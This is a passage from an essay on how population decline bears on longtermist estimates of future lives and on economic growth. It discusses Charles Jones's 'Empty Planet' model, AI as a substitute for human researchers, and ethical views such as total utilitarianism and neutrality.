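A small chance has a similar effect even if people stay on Earth. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper considers a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity survives for a billion years with ten billion lives per century, which alone contributes 100 trillion expected lives. Bad futures can't lower the average nearly as much, since even a 50 per cent chance of no future lives only halves it. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog rejects Thorstad's conclusion in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025) and cites an estimate of 10⁵² future people, a number that would still be enormous after Thorstad's corrections.

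This is a good reply to the claim that the expected number of lives must be small, but depopulation could still matter. If a shrinking population halved the one-in-a-million chance of settling the Solar System, the expected loss would be 5 × 10²⁰ lives, several million times more than in any of the Earth-bound cases. The effect of population on technology would then matter more than its direct effect on the number of births.

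The reply also depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate well. No evidence could show whether the chance of filling the Solar System is one in a million or one in a billion, yet the difference changes the expected number of lives a thousandfold. Newberry gives an example for a sceptical reader who sees a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of going further. He reports an expected 10²⁸ lives, but the inputs he lists imply only about 10²³. The error does not affect his argument, because both numbers are vast. Greaves and MacAskill themselves discuss the worry that tiny chances of enormous benefits should not decide what people do.

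### Economic growth when population shrinks

In *The End of Economic Growth?*, the economist Charles Jones (2022) explains how depopulation could hold back technology. He starts from the idea that incomes rise because people discover better ways of doing things. Once someone makes a discovery, everyone can use it, so average income depends on the total number of ideas.

In his simplest model, growth in income per person is proportional to the number of people. A constant population gives constant growth forever. If income now grows at rate g and population shrinks at rate h, growth after t years is

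growth = g × e^(−ht)

When population has halved, growth has halved too. Added up over all future years, this growth comes to g ÷ h, so income approaches a ceiling:

final income = present income × e^(g/h)

If income initially grows by 2 per cent a year (g) and population falls by 1 per cent a year (h), income eventually levels off at about 7.4 times its present level (e²). With a constant population, it would be about 400 times its present level after 300 years and still rising.

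Jones also has a version in which new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out:

final income = present income × [1 + g ÷ (γh)]^(γ/λ)

- γ measures how strongly the size of the population affects income. Jones uses estimates that put it at about 1/3.
- λ measures how much extra people add to research. It is 1 if they never duplicate each other's work, and lower if they do.

With g at 2 per cent, h at 1 per cent and λ at 1, final income is only 1.9 times the present level. Jones's example uses 1 per cent for both rates, which gives 2.7 times present income in the simplest version and 1.6 to 1.9 times in this version.

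The next table connects the model to fertility, assuming a replacement level of 2.05, generations of 30 years, and growth of 2 per cent a year when the decline begins.

| Constant TFR | Yearly fall in population | Final income, simplest version | Final income, ideas get harder to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.4% | × 100 | × 2.5 |
| 1.66 | 0.7% | × 17 | × 2.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.0% | × 6.8 | × 1.9 |
| 1.2 | 1.8% | × 3.1 | × 1.6 |

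In the simplest version of the model, the ceiling on income depends heavily on how far fertility falls. If ideas get harder to find, which Jones's evidence supports, then at any fertility rate below replacement, incomes roughly double before growth stops. Whether fertility stays below replacement then matters much more than how far below it falls.

Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet". People in it are richer than we are, but there are fewer and fewer of them. Incomes stagnate because the population keeps shrinking. In his model, even a small population keeps finding new ideas if its size stays constant, so its income rises without limit, though more and more slowly.

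Incomes could be lower than the model predicts. Geruso and Spears point out that Jones omits the work of keeping knowledge in use. If people have to learn and maintain every technology, a much smaller population might lose some technologies, and incomes could fall.

Jones also gives a reason to doubt that depopulation is always reversible. In a version of his model where people choose how many children to have, population and income both grow forever if a government pursuing society's best interests acts early. If it waits too long, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet. Like the ratchet that Geruso and Spears describe, this means that a delay of a century or two could be permanent. But the result comes from one model, which doesn't allow for groups that have many children whatever the economic conditions.

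### Education and artificial intelligence

Jones's argument concerns the number of people who produce ideas, which can rise while the total population falls. Bloom, Kuhn and Prettner argue in *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) that a population's health and education matter more for innovation than its size. With fewer children, families and governments can spend more on each child's schooling, and more women can take paid jobs. The demographers Guillaume Marois and Wolfgang Lutz are also optimistic about the economic effects (*Low fertility may persist and could be good for the economy*, 2026).

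Education could delay stagnation for a long time, since many talented people in poor countries never get the chance to do research. If better schooling allowed the share of people who do research to rise tenfold, the number of researchers could stay constant for 230 years while population shrank by 1 per cent a year. In the version of Jones's model where ideas get harder to find, final income would then be about 2.8 times the present level instead of 1.9. But the share can't rise forever, and once it stops rising, the number of researchers falls along with population and growth again fades towards zero.

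AI could remove the limit by doing research in people's place, since the supply of ideas would then no longer depend on how many children are born. In the simplest version of Jones's model, growth would continue at its present rate as long as people and machines together produced as much research as people do now. If only people could do some steps of the research, a declining population would still slow research down.

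Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, who expect low fertility to continue, write that "all of this could change with AI". In 2023, Geruso and Spears asked whether anyone should be confident that technology would replace human work before the number of scientists collapsed, and warned that "depopulation could win the race". That now looks unlikely. AI already does some research. The UN doesn't expect world population to start falling until the 2080s, and a collapse in the number of scientists would take centuries more. Even Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick don't forecast a decline in population until the 2050s. Depopulation is therefore a much weaker reason to expect stagnation than it would be if only people could do research.

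Digital minds would also change the count of future lives. Thorstad notes that a digital population designed to expand would be much more likely than humans to fill the space available to it. Its size would not depend on human birth rates. But an AI that does excellent research need not be conscious, and an AI that isn't conscious would not add to the number of lives. Newberry therefore treats digital persons as less likely than AI with general human abilities.

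### Is a smaller future worse?

Everything so far concerns how many people there will be and how well they will live. Chappell (2025), in *Debate*, separates such questions about the effects of depopulation from the ethical question of whether human lives have value in themselves. People who accept the same forecast can still disagree about whether it is bad news.

Some of the dispute is about facts. Many people welcome lower birth rates because they expect environmental benefits. Kuruc (2026), in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated*, argues that these benefits are much smaller than most people believe. For climate change, the main reason is that countries need to cut carbon emissions in the next few decades, and world population responds too slowly to lower birth rates to help much by then. This argument doesn't settle the matter for land and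 wildlife, on which a smaller population could have a larger effect over centuries. Nater (2025), in *Population collapse?*, rejects Geruso and Spears's claim that more people means a better quality of life for all.

People who agree on these facts could still disagree about the ethics. Greaves and MacAskill's main calculation adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, a view called total utilitarianism. On this view, a world that stabilises at 2 billion people is only a quarter as good as one that stabilises at 8 billion, if people live equally well and humanity lasts equally long in both. Others hold that creating additional happy people is not good in itself. Thorstad calls this view neutrality and notes that, if it is right, many efforts to raise the birth rate have little value. Under neutrality, the smaller world is worse only if it is worse for the people who live in it.

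Longtermists don't have to accept the total view. As Southan (2022) explains, Greaves and MacAskill argue that the case for longtermism can also rest on improving the lives of a large future population of roughly fixed size. Depopulation would weaken this argument too, because fewer people would benefit from such improvements.

People also disagree about the value of economic growth in a nearly empty world. In a 2022 discussion of *The End of Economic Growth?*, the economist Sam Kortum imagines the last million people on Earth and says he is "not sure I care if they're only 2.7 times richer than us". Jones's model gives their income, but it can't show whether stagnation at that level would be bad.
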